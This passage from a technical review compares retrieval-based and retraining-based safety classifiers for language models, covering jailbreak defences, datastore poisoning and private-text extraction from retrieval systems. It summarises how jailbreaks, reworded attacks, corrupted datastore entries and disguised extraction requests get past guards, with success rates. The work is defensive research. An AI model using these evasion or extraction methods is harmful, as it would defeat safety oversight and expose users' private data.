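| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |

The team updated the labels in CaseLaw's library, which did not require new embeddings because the posts stayed the same. They describe Class-RAG's library as editable but do not say whether they updated it too. Judging by its scores, they may not have. A system that still applied the old rules with 79% accuracy would be right on 79% of the 80% of posts whose labels had not changed, which is 63% of all posts, plus a few others by luck. Class-RAG's 66% is close to that. The team could also have updated the library, with the classifier failing to follow labels that moved towards "safe", as in the reversed-label test. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that voting adapts better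 than a language model that reads the examples.

A classifier can also retrieve written rules instead of labelled examples. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a hate-speech classifier that searches policy documents, so a company can edit a document to change which groups its policy protects, without relabelling old examples. However, a general rule may be harder to apply to a borderline post than a similar past decision.

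### Retrieved documents that change verdicts

Retrieved text can also influence a safety classifier when it is supposed to have no effect. Many assistants add documents to a user's question before answering, and a classifier may then check the combined text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on such text: three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, and two open models from OpenAI instructed to act as classifiers. For each of 6,795 harmful questions, the study compared each model's verdict on the question alone with its verdict on the question with five Wikipedia passages added.

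The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the most affected. It changed 24% of its verdicts, about 90% of them for the worse, so the share of harmful questions it missed rose by about 19 percentage points. When the models judged answers instead of questions, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The team checked 150 of these changes by hand and found 64% were for the worse.

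A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and randomly chosen passages also caused many of them. On 1,569 harmless questions, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but two thirds of those changes corrected errors. The most likely explanation is that encyclopaedia text made the whole input look more harmless, which reduced false alarms but also hid harmful requests.

She and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither helped much. Giving the larger OpenAI model more time to reason lowered the share of changed verdicts by 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Telling the models to ignore the passages reduced the number of changes in most cases, but for four of the five models, a larger share of the remaining changes on questions were for the worse.

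Unlike these classifiers, Class-RAG was trained on inputs that contained labelled, retrieved examples in a fixed format, so it could learn how to use them. The other classifiers had no such training to show them which part of the input to judge. Irrelevant examples from Class-RAG's original library still lowered its scores. Its errors may also go in the opposite direction, because it tended to answer "unsafe" when its examples and its training disagreed, whereas Wikipedia passages made the ordinary classifiers more likely to answer "safe".

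Chen and colleagues did not test Class-RAG on questions with documents attached. The documents would change the embedding of the input, so the search might return examples that match the documents instead of the question. Searching with the user's question alone would avoid this, if the software can separate it from the documents.

### Hate speech in languages with few labelled examples

In *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) tested whether labelled examples from other languages can help a hate speech classifier when the target language has little labelled data. They tested eight target languages. Class-RAG retrieves examples for each new input, whereas their method retrieves them before training. It starts with a small set of labelled posts in the target language and finds the nearest posts in a pool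 of about 266,000 labelled posts in other languages, two thirds of them English. It then fine-tunes a multilingual model on the small set and the retrieved posts together.

The team simulated scarcity by using between 10 and 2,000 posts in the target language. These are macro F1 scores with and without 2,000 retrieved posts:

| Language | 20 posts | 20 posts plus retrieval | 2,000 posts | 2,000 posts plus retrieval |
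| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 51.7 | 61.7 | 66.9 | 70.2 |
| French | 47.3 | 53.9 | 51.8 | 53.3 |
| German | 45.0 | 59.1 | 73.8 | 77.8 |
| Hindi | 46.9 | 53.7 | 57.1 | 60.5 |
| Italian | 54.3 | 67.1 | 76.4 | 77.6 |
| Portuguese | 48.1 | 68.6 | 72.7 | 71.7 |
| Spanish | 49.9 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Turkish | 55.4 | 70.1 | 88.5 | 87.4 |

With only 20 posts in the target language, retrieval raised the score by about 12 points on average. With 2,000 such posts, it added little more than one point on average and slightly lowered the score in three languages. In five of the eight languages, average scores were lower with 20,000 retrieved posts than with 2,000.

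Much of the gain seems to come from having labelled posts in other languages, rather than from choosing the nearest ones. An earlier method trains the model on 20,000 English posts and then on posts in the target language. With 20 target-language posts, it averaged 62.1 across the eight languages, almost the same as retrieval. Retrieval used only a tenth as many additional posts. It also did not require developers to choose an English dataset, whereas the earlier method's scores are the best of three such choices.

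Some of the retrieved labels were questionable. A Spanish post telling someone to shut up, labelled hateful in its dataset, retrieved an equally abusive English post labelled "not hateful". A harmless Spanish post about a man happy in his own country retrieved an English insult about someone's girlfriend, labelled hateful. A few such mismatches may do little harm when a model trains on 2,000 retrieved posts, but a classifier that sees only four examples for each verdict is much more vulnerable to a bad one.

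Ghorbanpour and colleagues also tried replacing some near-duplicates with more varied posts. This made little difference in most languages, but it raised the average for Turkish from 79.7 to 80.8 with 2,000 retrieved posts. All eight languages are widely spoken, and the embedding model already covered them. A language that the embedding model represents poorly would be a harder test, because the search might fail.

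## Storing past attacks versus retraining the safety classifier

When people find a new way to get harmful answers out of a language model, its developers can add examples of the attack to a datastore or retrain the classifier that should have caught it. Class-RAG uses a datastore because retraining typically took days or weeks. In 2026 a Chinese security company reported retraining its classifier in 16 to 24 hours. The choice now depends less on speed and more on how well each method recognises variations of an attack without refusing harmless requests.

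Most of the attacks in this research are jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model or its safety classifier fails to recognise it. Researchers report the attack success rate (the share of these prompts that get through) and the false-refusal rate (the share of harmless prompts that the system blocks). Both rates are needed to judge a system, because one that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

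### Storing requests with refusals

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, proposed a method that needs no separate classifier. The model that answers the user first reads a few stored refusals of similar requests. The method has three steps:

1. Developers fill the datastore with 50,000 undisguised harmful requests, each with a refusal.
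2. When someone reports a new attack, a program applies the same disguise to a batch of other harmful requests. A model that reliably refuses the undisguised versions supplies the refusals, and the program stores them with the disguised requests.
3. For each user prompt, the system retrieves the four most similar stored requests and places them in the model's input with their refusals, after an instruction to answer safely.

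The second step is cheap because most models already refuse undisguised requests. But developers have to understand the disguise well enough to reproduce it.

The team tested this on three attacks and three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. One attack translates the request into another language, one gives the model a false reason to relax its rules, and one hides the request inside a routine editing task. In a preliminary study, putting four examples of the matching attack in the input lowered the average success rate to below 10%. For two of the three attacks, 8 to 16 entries were enough for nearly perfect retrieval from pools of up to 50,000. Retrieval was less accurate for translated requests, which the team attributes to prompts in other languages already in the pool.

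The next table gives average success rates for the full system, with 100 stored examples of each attack. For comparison, it includes a defence that shows the model the same few refusals every time.

| Attack | No defence | Same refusals every time | Retrieved refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| False reason | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hidden in an editing task | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

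The last column averages 10.0%, close to the preliminary result, but one attack still succeeded a fifth of the time. That attack succeeded 10.2% of the time against Llama 3.1 and 32.6% against Qwen. The search works almost perfectly for this attack, so the difference probably comes from how well each model follows the examples.

The system also places four refusals before every harmless question, because the datastore contains only refusals. Average scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge hardly fell, but these test questions seldom resemble harmful requests. A better test would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to store bleach safely, but the paper gives no false-refusal rate. Retrieval also increased memory use from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes and the time for a set of knowledge questions from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds.

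### Storing prompts, techniques and answers

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses three datastores, which hold about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 research papers on attack techniques, and about 900 harmful answers that models gave to jailbreaks. The system first compares a new prompt with the three most similar stored prompts and refuses if they match closely. Otherwise, a language model checks the prompt against the summaries. If the prompt passes, the protected model answers it, and the system compares the answer with the stored ones before releasing it.

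Software regularly searches for new papers and public collections of jailbreaks and adds their contents to the datastores without human review. The system also stores prompts that pass the first checks but whose answers fail the last one, so that it can catch similar prompts earlier.

With ChatGLM3-6B as the protected model, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks, while the best of the other classifiers, Llama Guard 4, detected 72.0%. However, GuardrailAgent's datastores already contained material on several of the tested attacks, so the 93.9% figure doesn't measure performance on new ones. It detected all attacks that reuse a fixed template. For two attacks in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, it detected between 70% and 91% across three protected models.

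GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. If one prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, a 1.6% rate would produce about 170 false alarms for every jailbreak detected. Although some of the harmless prompts involved role-play, they were fairly easy to classify because ChatGPT wrote them when asked for legal and harmless prompts.

To test learning from experience, the team started with an empty system and turned off the search for outside material. The input checks' detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 jailbreaks. Learning from experience again worked best for fixed templates and much less well for prompts that a model keeps rewriting.

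This kind of learning depends on the final check catching attacks that the input checks miss. In a separate test with full datastores, Chang and colleagues used only jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. The input checks missed 13.7% of these jailbreaks, and the final check caught only 15.9% of the ones they missed. The system therefore could not learn from about five in six of its most serious mistakes.

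### Pairing reasons to refuse with reasons to allow

A datastore that contains only attacks can lead a system to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores conditions for refusing a request together with conditions for allowing a similar one. For example, an entry on weapons might block requests that use a story or research project as a pretext for seeking operational detail, but allow discussion of safety measures.

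Each entry also records the attack's general technique, such as persuasion or encoding, using eight named categories and a catch-all. The system searches by technique more than by topic, so an entry about a weapons request could help classify a fraud request that uses the same kind of excuse.

Membrane learns from pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. After the guard has classified both, a language model decides whether to create an entry, revise an existing one, delete one that led the guard to misclassify a prompt, or do nothing. Another model writes the text of the entry, and ordinary software rejects duplicates and badly formed entries. When a user sends a prompt, the system retrieves several entries, a language model discards the irrelevant ones, and the guard uses the rest to classify the prompt. In the main experiments, all these models were copies of Qwen3-8B.

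Choi and colleagues built the system in stages, which shows how much each part contributes. These figures are averages over undisguised harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

| What the guard can consult | Attack success | False refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| Past prompts with their verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| Descriptions of attack techniques | 15.5% | 13.7% |
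| Descriptions with conditions for allowing | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| The same, written from pairs of prompts | 13.2% | 3.7% |
| The same, without irrelevant entries | 11.2% | 3.9% |

Storing past prompts alone helped only modestly. These entries are the closest to those in Class-RAG's library, although Class-RAG trains its classifier to use the examples. Storing a description of the attack technique helped much more but more than tripled false refusals. Adding space for conditions that allow a request barely reduced false refusals. They fell more when the system also had a harmless prompt to base those conditions on.

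In the main test, the datastore already contained examples of all six kinds of jailbreak, applied to other requests. Membrane let through 11% of the jailbreaks on average and refused 4% of harmless prompts. GuardReasoner, a classifier with fixed weights, let through 28% and refused 7%. The jailbreak figures count every harmful prompt that the guard admits, even if the protected model would then refuse it, so they are not comparable with the attack success rates for Safety Context Retrieval.

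Results were weaker for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Membrane let through 30% of harmful tasks, and 53% when the attack was based on persuasion. It refused 10% of harmless tasks, while two other systems with memories refused about 30% and 53%.

The benefit also depends on the size of the guard. The system let through 85.0% of one kind of jailbreak with Qwen3-4B as the guard, compared with 20.5% with Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many weights. Reading all the entries also takes time. Each verdict took 12.9 seconds on the team's hardware, or 2.3 seconds without the step that discards irrelevant entries.

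### Retraining in less than a day

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues made an early case for fine-tuning a model on a few examples of an attack as soon as someone observes it. This made the attack succeed much less often. Chen and colleagues object that frequent fine-tuning is expensive, can make a model forget other things and may have to be repeated for every model a company uses. They claim that Safety Context Retrieval gives better protection, but their tables do not compare it with Rapid Response.

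Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a more automated process called SESG, short for Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails. The security company Sangfor Technologies uses it to update a classifier with 1.7 billion weights. All the performance figures are the company's own, and its staff helped to write the paper. An update has four main steps:

1. Sangfor's security team confirms a new threat, describes it and supplies at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours.
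2. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples in about five hours. For a new disguise, they work out its rewriting rules and apply them to a large stock of ordinary requests. For a new kind of harm, they write variations on the examples and harmless requests about the same topic.
3. Other software checks the examples for about three hours. It also runs the current classifier eight times on each one, and keeps all those that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about and some of the easy ones.
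4. A training program fine-tunes a new classifier from the original base model in about six hours, using the examples kept from this update and all earlier ones.

These steps take 16 hours in total. SESG then tests the classifier using F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. The classifier goes into use if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and its score on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG generates new examples and tries again. In the remaining cases, SESG uses reinforcement learning, which adds about eight hours. Sangfor's previous process took 40 to 90 hours.

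The 16 to 24 hours do not include waiting for 30 examples of a threat to appear or for the final release review. The method can therefore be fast for a threat that is already spreading but slow for a rare one.

Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats, meaning that the updated classifier met the company's criteria. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. After two failed attempts, the company passed it to human specialists. The paper gives detailed results for six of the threats. For two of these, it also compares the original classifier's detection and false-alarm rates with those of the updated one:

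| Threat | Detected before | Detected after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Role-play disguises | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original classifier caught nearly all the harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked two thirds of the harmless ones. The retraining data corrected this by including harmless requests in the same style. A datastore that contains only refusals could not have corrected it.

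The updates also largely preserved general performance. On six public safety benchmarks, the final classifier's F1 scores ranged from 0.2 points below the original's to 3.0 points above.

### Finding gaps by distance from the training data

SESG also compares new conversations with the classifier's training data. It does this to find topics that the training data does not cover, so here a lack of near neighbours is the useful result. It uses an embedding model to represent each conversation and calculates a novelty score:

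s(x) = (1/k) × Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

where φ(x) is the embedding of the new conversation, the sum runs over its k nearest training examples x′, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. SESG sets k to 10, so the score is the average distance to the ten nearest examples.

If all ten neighbours have a similarity of 0.95, the score is 0.05. If only one has a similarity of 0.95 and the other nine have 0.60, the score is (0.05 + 9 × 0.40) / 10, or about 0.37. A topic with a single training example therefore still counts as new. That suits a system built around retraining, since a classifier may not learn much from one example.

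SESG calculates the same score for every training example, without counting the example as its own neighbour, and treats a new score as unusually high if it is above the 99th percentile of these scores. About 1% of ordinary conversations, or 10,000 in a million, would exceed this threshold even if nothing had changed. SESG therefore groups the flagged conversations by similarity and sends a group to the security team only if it contains at least 30 conversations. People then decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless new topic or noise.

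The minimum of 30 keeps the workload manageable but filters out the rare cases that a datastore might help with. A harmful request that appears only once never reaches a person this way, even if its score is very high.

Distance from the training data also doesn't measure harm or error. A popular new video game could produce a large group of distant requests, while a harmful request close to familiar harmless ones could go unnoticed. Sangfor uses the score only to look for new kinds of harmful content. It learns about new disguises from customer reports, its own tests, research papers and security forums, because disguises vary too much to detect reliably with automatic methods. Ming and colleagues report that even for new content, Sangfor learns of most gaps through customers.

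### Do stored attacks help against new variants?

Ming and colleagues argue that a memory can store only attacks the system has already encountered, and that it generalises weakly to variants of those attacks. They cite Membrane as an example but did not test it or any other system with a memory.

Their first point applies to retraining too, since SESG needs 30 examples before it can start. Membrane can write an entry after a single pair of prompts. Seven pairs gave it about 20 of the 33 points it eventually gained on its combined score, but no smaller number was tested, so this doesn't show how well one entry works.

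Retraining Sangfor's classifier on earlier threats also didn't help it much with later ones. Five updates for other threats raised its F1 score on disguises that use mathematical symbols from 58.0 to only 68.7. SESG then trained it on these disguises, which raised the score to 97.0. Updates for earlier threats raised the scores on the five threats after the first by about 7 points on average.

How well stored attacks help with variants depends on what has changed. If an attacker puts a different request inside the same template, the stored and new prompts share much of their text. This explains how Safety Context Retrieval could find the right examples with so few entries, and why GuardrailAgent did so well on fixed templates.

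Chang and colleagues also tested reworded attacks. They had a language model replace words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled the stored ones closely enough to trigger a refusal. This worked for 16.1% of the prompts, but the check against summaries of attack techniques caught most of those. In the end, 3.3% passed both checks and 1.4% produced a harmful answer. Without rewording, 6.9% had passed both checks and 4.9% had produced a harmful answer.

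The team suggests that rewording also weakened the jailbreaks. The program stopped as soon as a reworded prompt got past the comparison with stored prompts. A determined attacker would have kept looking for a version that also avoided the other checks and produced a harmful answer.

A new technique is even harder to defend against. In the preliminary study by Chen and colleagues, an attack that gives the model a false reason succeeded 53.4% of the time. Showing the model refusals of the editing-task attack lowered this to 42.5%, which was no better than the 40.6% with general refusals. In the same study, however, a datastore containing only undisguised requests lowered the average success rates of four other attacks from 30–45% to 2.5–16%. The stored requests could match these attacks in topic, even though none used the same disguise.

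In the best test, Choi and colleagues left out each of six attacks in turn and filled the datastore with entries based on the other five. Prompts using the omitted attack got through 23.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.8% with no entries, although the 52.8% average also includes undisguised requests. After Membrane learned from a series of prompts that used the omitted attack, the average fell to 12.7%. Entries about other attacks therefore helped a lot, but the attack based on persuasion still got through 46.6% of the time before Membrane had learned from examples of it.

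For agents, entries about other attacks seem to have helped much less. About 44% of harmful tasks got through, compared with 36% when the guard had no entries. False refusals fell from about 14% to 6%, so the guard had mainly become more permissive. The averages again cover slightly different sets, but there is little sign that the entries helped the guard recognise new attacks on agents.

Choi and colleagues also report that entries based on one attack keep 87% of their combined score when tested on another (80.8, down from 92.8). But the guard scored about 60 with no entries, so only roughly 63% of the improvement carried over. For agents, the score on other attacks was 69.5. A guard without entries scored 71.5, though on a set that also included undisguised requests.

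So the objection largely holds for stored prompts but is weaker against written descriptions of techniques, at least for ordinary requests. Retraining also handled variants of a single technique well. After its updates, Sangfor's classifier scored between 92 and 97 on versions of three disguises that its team had reproduced from academic papers and not used in training.

### The same examples in a datastore and in the weights

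Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the examples that Membrane had used to write its entries. The table gives results for attacks not included in those examples. Success rates are averages, and false-refusal rates are ranges over the six attacks.

| System | Attack success | False refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membrane, with entries about other attacks | 23.5% | 2.5–5.0% |
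| Membrane, after learning from the omitted attack | 12.7% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.9% | 17.5–20.4% |

After learning, Membrane averaged slightly higher on the combined score, at 90.9 to the fine-tuned classifier's 88.9, but the two behaved very differently. The fine-tuned classifier stopped nearly all harmful prompts, including attacks it had never seen, but it also refused almost a fifth of harmless ones. Its scores were almost the same on all six attacks, which suggests that it had become stricter in general rather than learned to recognise each technique.

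Tests with harmless prompts that sound harmful support this. On two collections written by other researchers, the fine-tuned classifiers refused 52.5% and 94.1% of the prompts. Membrane refused 9.1% and 33.5%, and the guard without a memory refused 16.0% and 56.9%. Llama Guard 3 in its original form refused the fewest, 2.8% and 18.7%, but it also caught fewer plainly harmful prompts.

This is weak evidence against Sangfor's kind of retraining. The fine-tuned classifiers learned from a small set of examples, half of them harmful. Sangfor's original classifier learned from about 200,000 records, and each update adds thousands of balanced examples. False-alarm rates of 1.5% and 1.7% on two threats suggest that this approach avoids much of the problem, but Sangfor measured them on different prompts. A direct comparison would test both methods on the same newly discovered attack and measure false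 refusals on the same real traffic.

The methods could also work together. A datastore could cover a new attack from the first few examples until the company has enough to retrain the classifier, and developers could then delete any entries that cause false refusals. The 1.7-billion-weight classifier would still classify with a single token, so most of the overhead of retrieval would be temporary.

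### Wrong entries and who can add them

Mistakes can enter a datastore without an attacker, as happened with GuardrailAgent. It selects public jailbreak collections partly by likes and downloads, and these collections contain harmless prompts, including a request to act as a coding mentor and another for a travel itinerary. As a result, the system blocked a request for a debugging exercise for interns and another for a one-day tour of Rome. Chang and colleagues attribute such errors to cautious matching, but in these two cases the stored prompts look wrongly labelled. Deleting them would correct the mistake, which a stricter similarity threshold would only hide.

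Because GuardrailAgent collects attacks automatically and its design has no human check, anyone who publishes a popular collection may be able to add entries to its datastore.

Choi and colleagues tested attacks meant to corrupt Membrane. In the milder one, the attacker controlled the feedback but could add entries only through the normal learning process. False refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4% when 20% of the entries were meant to make the guard refuse harmless prompts. Attack success rose only from 2.1% to 2.5% when the same share was meant to make it accept harmful prompts. The search retrieved few of the wrong entries, and the filter for irrelevant entries removed more than a third of the wrong entries it did retrieve.

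An attacker who could write directly to the datastore did more damage, raising false refusals to 32.1%, but attack success still never exceeded 2.5%. As in Class-RAG's reversed-label test, it was much easier to make the system refuse harmless prompts than accept harmful ones. An attacker could use these false refusals to block a whole topic for other users. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows the guard's instructions and writes entries to exploit them, which could be more dangerous.

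Multiplying the similarity scores of unreviewed entries by 0.1 brought false refusals back to 10.8%, and the guard never retrieved the incorrect entries. It would probably also ignore correct entries until a person reviewed them. The reduction applies only to entries that bypass the normal learning process. Entries added through that process start with full weight, so the reduction would not stop an attacker who controls the feedback.

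Accidental errors in the feedback seem to matter less. When Membrane learned from new attacks, another language model judged which of the guard's decisions had been right. Replacing that model's judgements with the correct labels changed the combined score by at most 1.6 points for any attack on ordinary requests. A bigger weakness is that Membrane relies on having a matching harmless prompt for each harmful one. The experiments took these from the test collection, but real attackers will not provide them. Without such pairs, false refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3% for ordinary requests and from 6.3% to 26.2% for agents.

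Retraining is also vulnerable to bad examples. SESG's language models could generate thousands of wrong training examples from one poor description, which is partly why Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation at the start of every update. Each new classifier starts from the original base model, so the company can return to the previous version, remove the bad examples and train again. This takes most of another day, whereas deleting a datastore entry takes effect at once.

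## Leakage of private text from the datastore

A stranger's query may retrieve private text from a datastore until developers delete the entry, which they can do immediately. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested this risk on the kNN-LM in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*. A public model with private emails in its datastore leaked phone numbers and addresses from those emails, even though it had never been trained on them.

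### Private emails in a kNN-LM

In the study's scenario, a company such as a bank offers the public a language model that it improves with private text. An outsider can ask the system to continue a text or to give its perplexity on one, but can't see the weights or the datastore. If a person runs a kNN-LM over their own mailbox for their own use, no outsider can query it.

The private text was about 500,000 emails from employees of Enron, a former energy company. Huang and colleagues started with the smallest GPT-2 and fine-tuned it on the emails, put them in its datastore, or did both. They then had each system generate 10,000 texts from openings that often come before a phone number, email address or web address. They ranked the texts by how much more probable each was under the system than under a model that had not been given the emails, and counted the real identifiers from the emails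 that appeared in the top 1,000.

In a second test, the team looked for whole emails. They kept the top 5,000 of 100,000 generated texts and counted those that overlapped substantially with some email, defined as a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

| Where the emails are | Perplexity on unseen emails | Phone numbers | Email addresses | Web addresses | All identifiers | Texts close to an email |
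| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 30.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights | 20.63 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 28 | 620 |
| Datastore | 18.41 | 11 | 16 | 8 | 35 | 591 |
| Both | 16.12 | 25 | 23 | 6 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a private datastore is a greater risk than fine-tuning on the same text, but the evidence for this is weak. The model with a datastore leaked only seven more identifiers than the fine-tuned model, a difference that could easily be chance, and five of the seven are web addresses. The fine-tuned model leaked more whole emails, 620 compared with 591. The table better supports two other conclusions, that a datastore leaks private text even when the weights contain none, and that combining a datastore with fine-tuning leaks the most identifiers.

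The emails contain about 3,800 different identifiers, and the system that leaked the most leaked only 1.4% of them. An outsider with more time or some knowledge of a particular employee might recover more. The counts in the last column are hard to interpret because several generated texts may resemble the same email.

The mixing formula explains how the datastore leaks. If the nearest entry comes from an email with a phone number and gets most of the neighbours' weight, the next digit of that number has a probability close to λ, even if the model alone gives it a very low probability. Huang and colleagues tried values of λ up to 0.5. Each correct digit also makes the text more like the stored email, so the next search is likely to return the next entry from the same email.

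Raising λ lowered perplexity but increased the number of identifiers recovered. Raising k, the number of neighbours, lowered both. With more neighbours, a single email has less influence on the prediction. For the same reason, a rare word with five entries gets very little probability from 1,024 neighbours, so a setting that improves privacy can make the datastore worse at recalling rare text.

### Removing identifiers

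The most effective protection was to replace every identifier before building the datastore and fine-tuning the model. Huang and colleagues tried three replacements: a marker that normally ends a text, a dummy such as a made-up phone number, and a randomly chosen public identifier of the same type.

They also tried using separate models to embed the stored contexts and the current text, whereas a kNN-LM normally uses one model for both. This let them fine-tune one model on the original emails and the other on the cleaned ones. The model that embeds the current text matters more for privacy because it also supplies the system's own next-word prediction. Each cell below gives the perplexity, followed by the number of identifiers recovered. Without any cleaning, these were 16.12 and 54.

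| Replacement | Both models trained on cleaned emails | Original emails used only for the stored-text model | Original emails used only for the current-text model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-of-text marker | 16.83 / 0 | 16.24 / 0 | 16.32 / 16 |
| Dummy identifier | 16.51 / 0 | 16.29 / 0 | 16.16 / 22 |
| Random public identifier | 16.38 / 0 | 16.29 / 1 | 16.20 / 23 |

Cleaning everything stopped the leakage and raised perplexity by no more than 0.7 points. The best compromise was to use the original emails only for the stored-text model, which gave a perplexity of 16.24 with no identifiers recovered. In the last column, the datastore was clean but the model making the predictions had trained on the original emails, and 16 to 23 identifiers still leaked. Cleaning the datastore therefore does not prevent leakage of text memorised in the model's weights.

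Removing identifiers protects only text that software can recognise as private. Phone numbers and addresses have predictable forms, so the team could find them with regular expressions, which match patterns of characters. A sentence such as "the new head of trading is leaving because of her diagnosis" contains no identifier, but colleagues would know who it meant. A plan to buy another company may be confidential without mentioning a person. The team also appears to have used the same patterns to remove identifiers and to count leaks. An identifier in an unusual format would have stayed in the datastore, and any leak of it would not have been counted.

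### Replacing private entries with public text

To reduce leakage of private text that software can't identify, Huang and colleagues tried filling the datastore with Wikipedia articles instead of emails. They combined this with different models for the embeddings, including one they fine-tuned on the emails and a small amount of public text.

| Stored text | Stored-text model | Current-text model | Perplexity | Texts close to an email |
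| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emails | Emails | Emails | 16.12 | 656 |
| None | not applicable | Emails | 20.63 | 620 |
| Wikipedia | Emails | Emails | 21.46 | 561 |
| Wikipedia | Mixed | Mixed | 21.10 | 601 |
| Wikipedia | Mixed | Emails | 21.43 | 498 |
| Wikipedia | Emails | Public | 31.57 | 54 |
| Wikipedia | Public | Public | 33.60 | 0 |

None of these combinations gives both a useful model and good privacy. Switching from emails to Wikipedia lowered the number of recovered texts by only 14.5% and made perplexity worse than with no datastore. Using the public model for the current text gave a perplexity of 31.57, worse than the 30.28 of the original GPT-2, which needed no private emails. The paper nonetheless describes this approach as a way to cut leakage with only a slight loss.

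Adding 50,000 emails to the Wikipedia datastore worked somewhat better. Compared with the fine-tuned model alone, this lowered perplexity from 20.63 to 19.16 and left the number of recovered texts almost unchanged, at 617. Huang and colleagues describe all these methods as preliminary. Leaving a text out of both the datastore and the training data, as in the SILO experiment with the Harry Potter books, avoids leakage, but the model loses the text's benefits.

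### Systems that place retrieved text in the input

A kNN-LM reveals a stored email one token at a time, through the email's effect on the probabilities of the next token. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model has whole passages in its input and can repeat them. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared six published attacks meant to make models repeat these passages. They tested 14 language models and four text collections: the Enron emails and one each on science, medicine and finance. For each attack, the attacker had 200 queries and could see only the system's answers.

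The attacks have two parts. One chooses queries that make the search return passages it has not returned before, and the other tries to persuade the model to repeat them. The team measured coverage, which is the number of different passages retrieved as a share of the most that 200 queries could retrieve, and the trigger rate, which is the share of queries that made the model reveal a passage. The share of passages leaked was close to the product of the two:

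share leaked ≈ coverage × trigger rate

With one attack on the Enron emails, coverage was about 87% for both Gemini-3-flash and Qwen-3-235B. Gemini's trigger rate was 88.5%, so the formula predicted that 77% of passages would leak, and 72.3% did. Qwen's trigger rate was only 0.5%, and 0.5% leaked.

Other attacks worked on Qwen, although it looks safe on this evidence. The table shows the share of Enron passages leaked, averaged over three versions of the retrieval system.

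| Model | The attack described above | The most effective of the six attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-flash | 72.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.7% | 73.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 10.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.5% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1% | 64.4% |

These percentages are shares of what 200 queries could retrieve, not of the whole collection. If each query retrieved only one passage, 88.3% would mean at least 176 different passages, and systems usually retrieve several per query. The kNN-LM experiment used the same emails but measured different things, so the results don't show how much worse the newer design is.

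Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.58 between a standard test of this ability and the trigger rate. That leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, but the direction makes sense because a request to repeat the retrieved text is also an instruction. Leakage also rose with faithfulness, the extent to which a system's answers stick to the retrieved passages. Adding a model that summarises the passages reduced both leakage and faithfulness. Adding one that rewrites the user's query before searching increased coverage, particularly for badly designed attacks. Developers who add query rewriting to improve ordinary searches may therefore increase leakage without noticing.

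In a test with DeepSeek-V3 and the financial texts, a language model that checked each query for suspicious intent reduced leakage to 2% or less for all six attacks. Disguising the request to repeat passages as part of an ordinary task raised leakage to as much as 59.6%, even with this filter in place. A second filter, which blocked answers that overlapped too much with the retrieved text, lowered the maximum to 30.0%, but this kind of filter can also block legitimate answers that need to quote a document.

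Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in these systems. They describe five places where private text can leak: the original documents, the database of embeddings, the retrieved passages, the answers and the users' own prompts. Leaks of prompts don't involve the stored examples. If a system logs or caches what people ask, a later answer may reveal one user's question to another.

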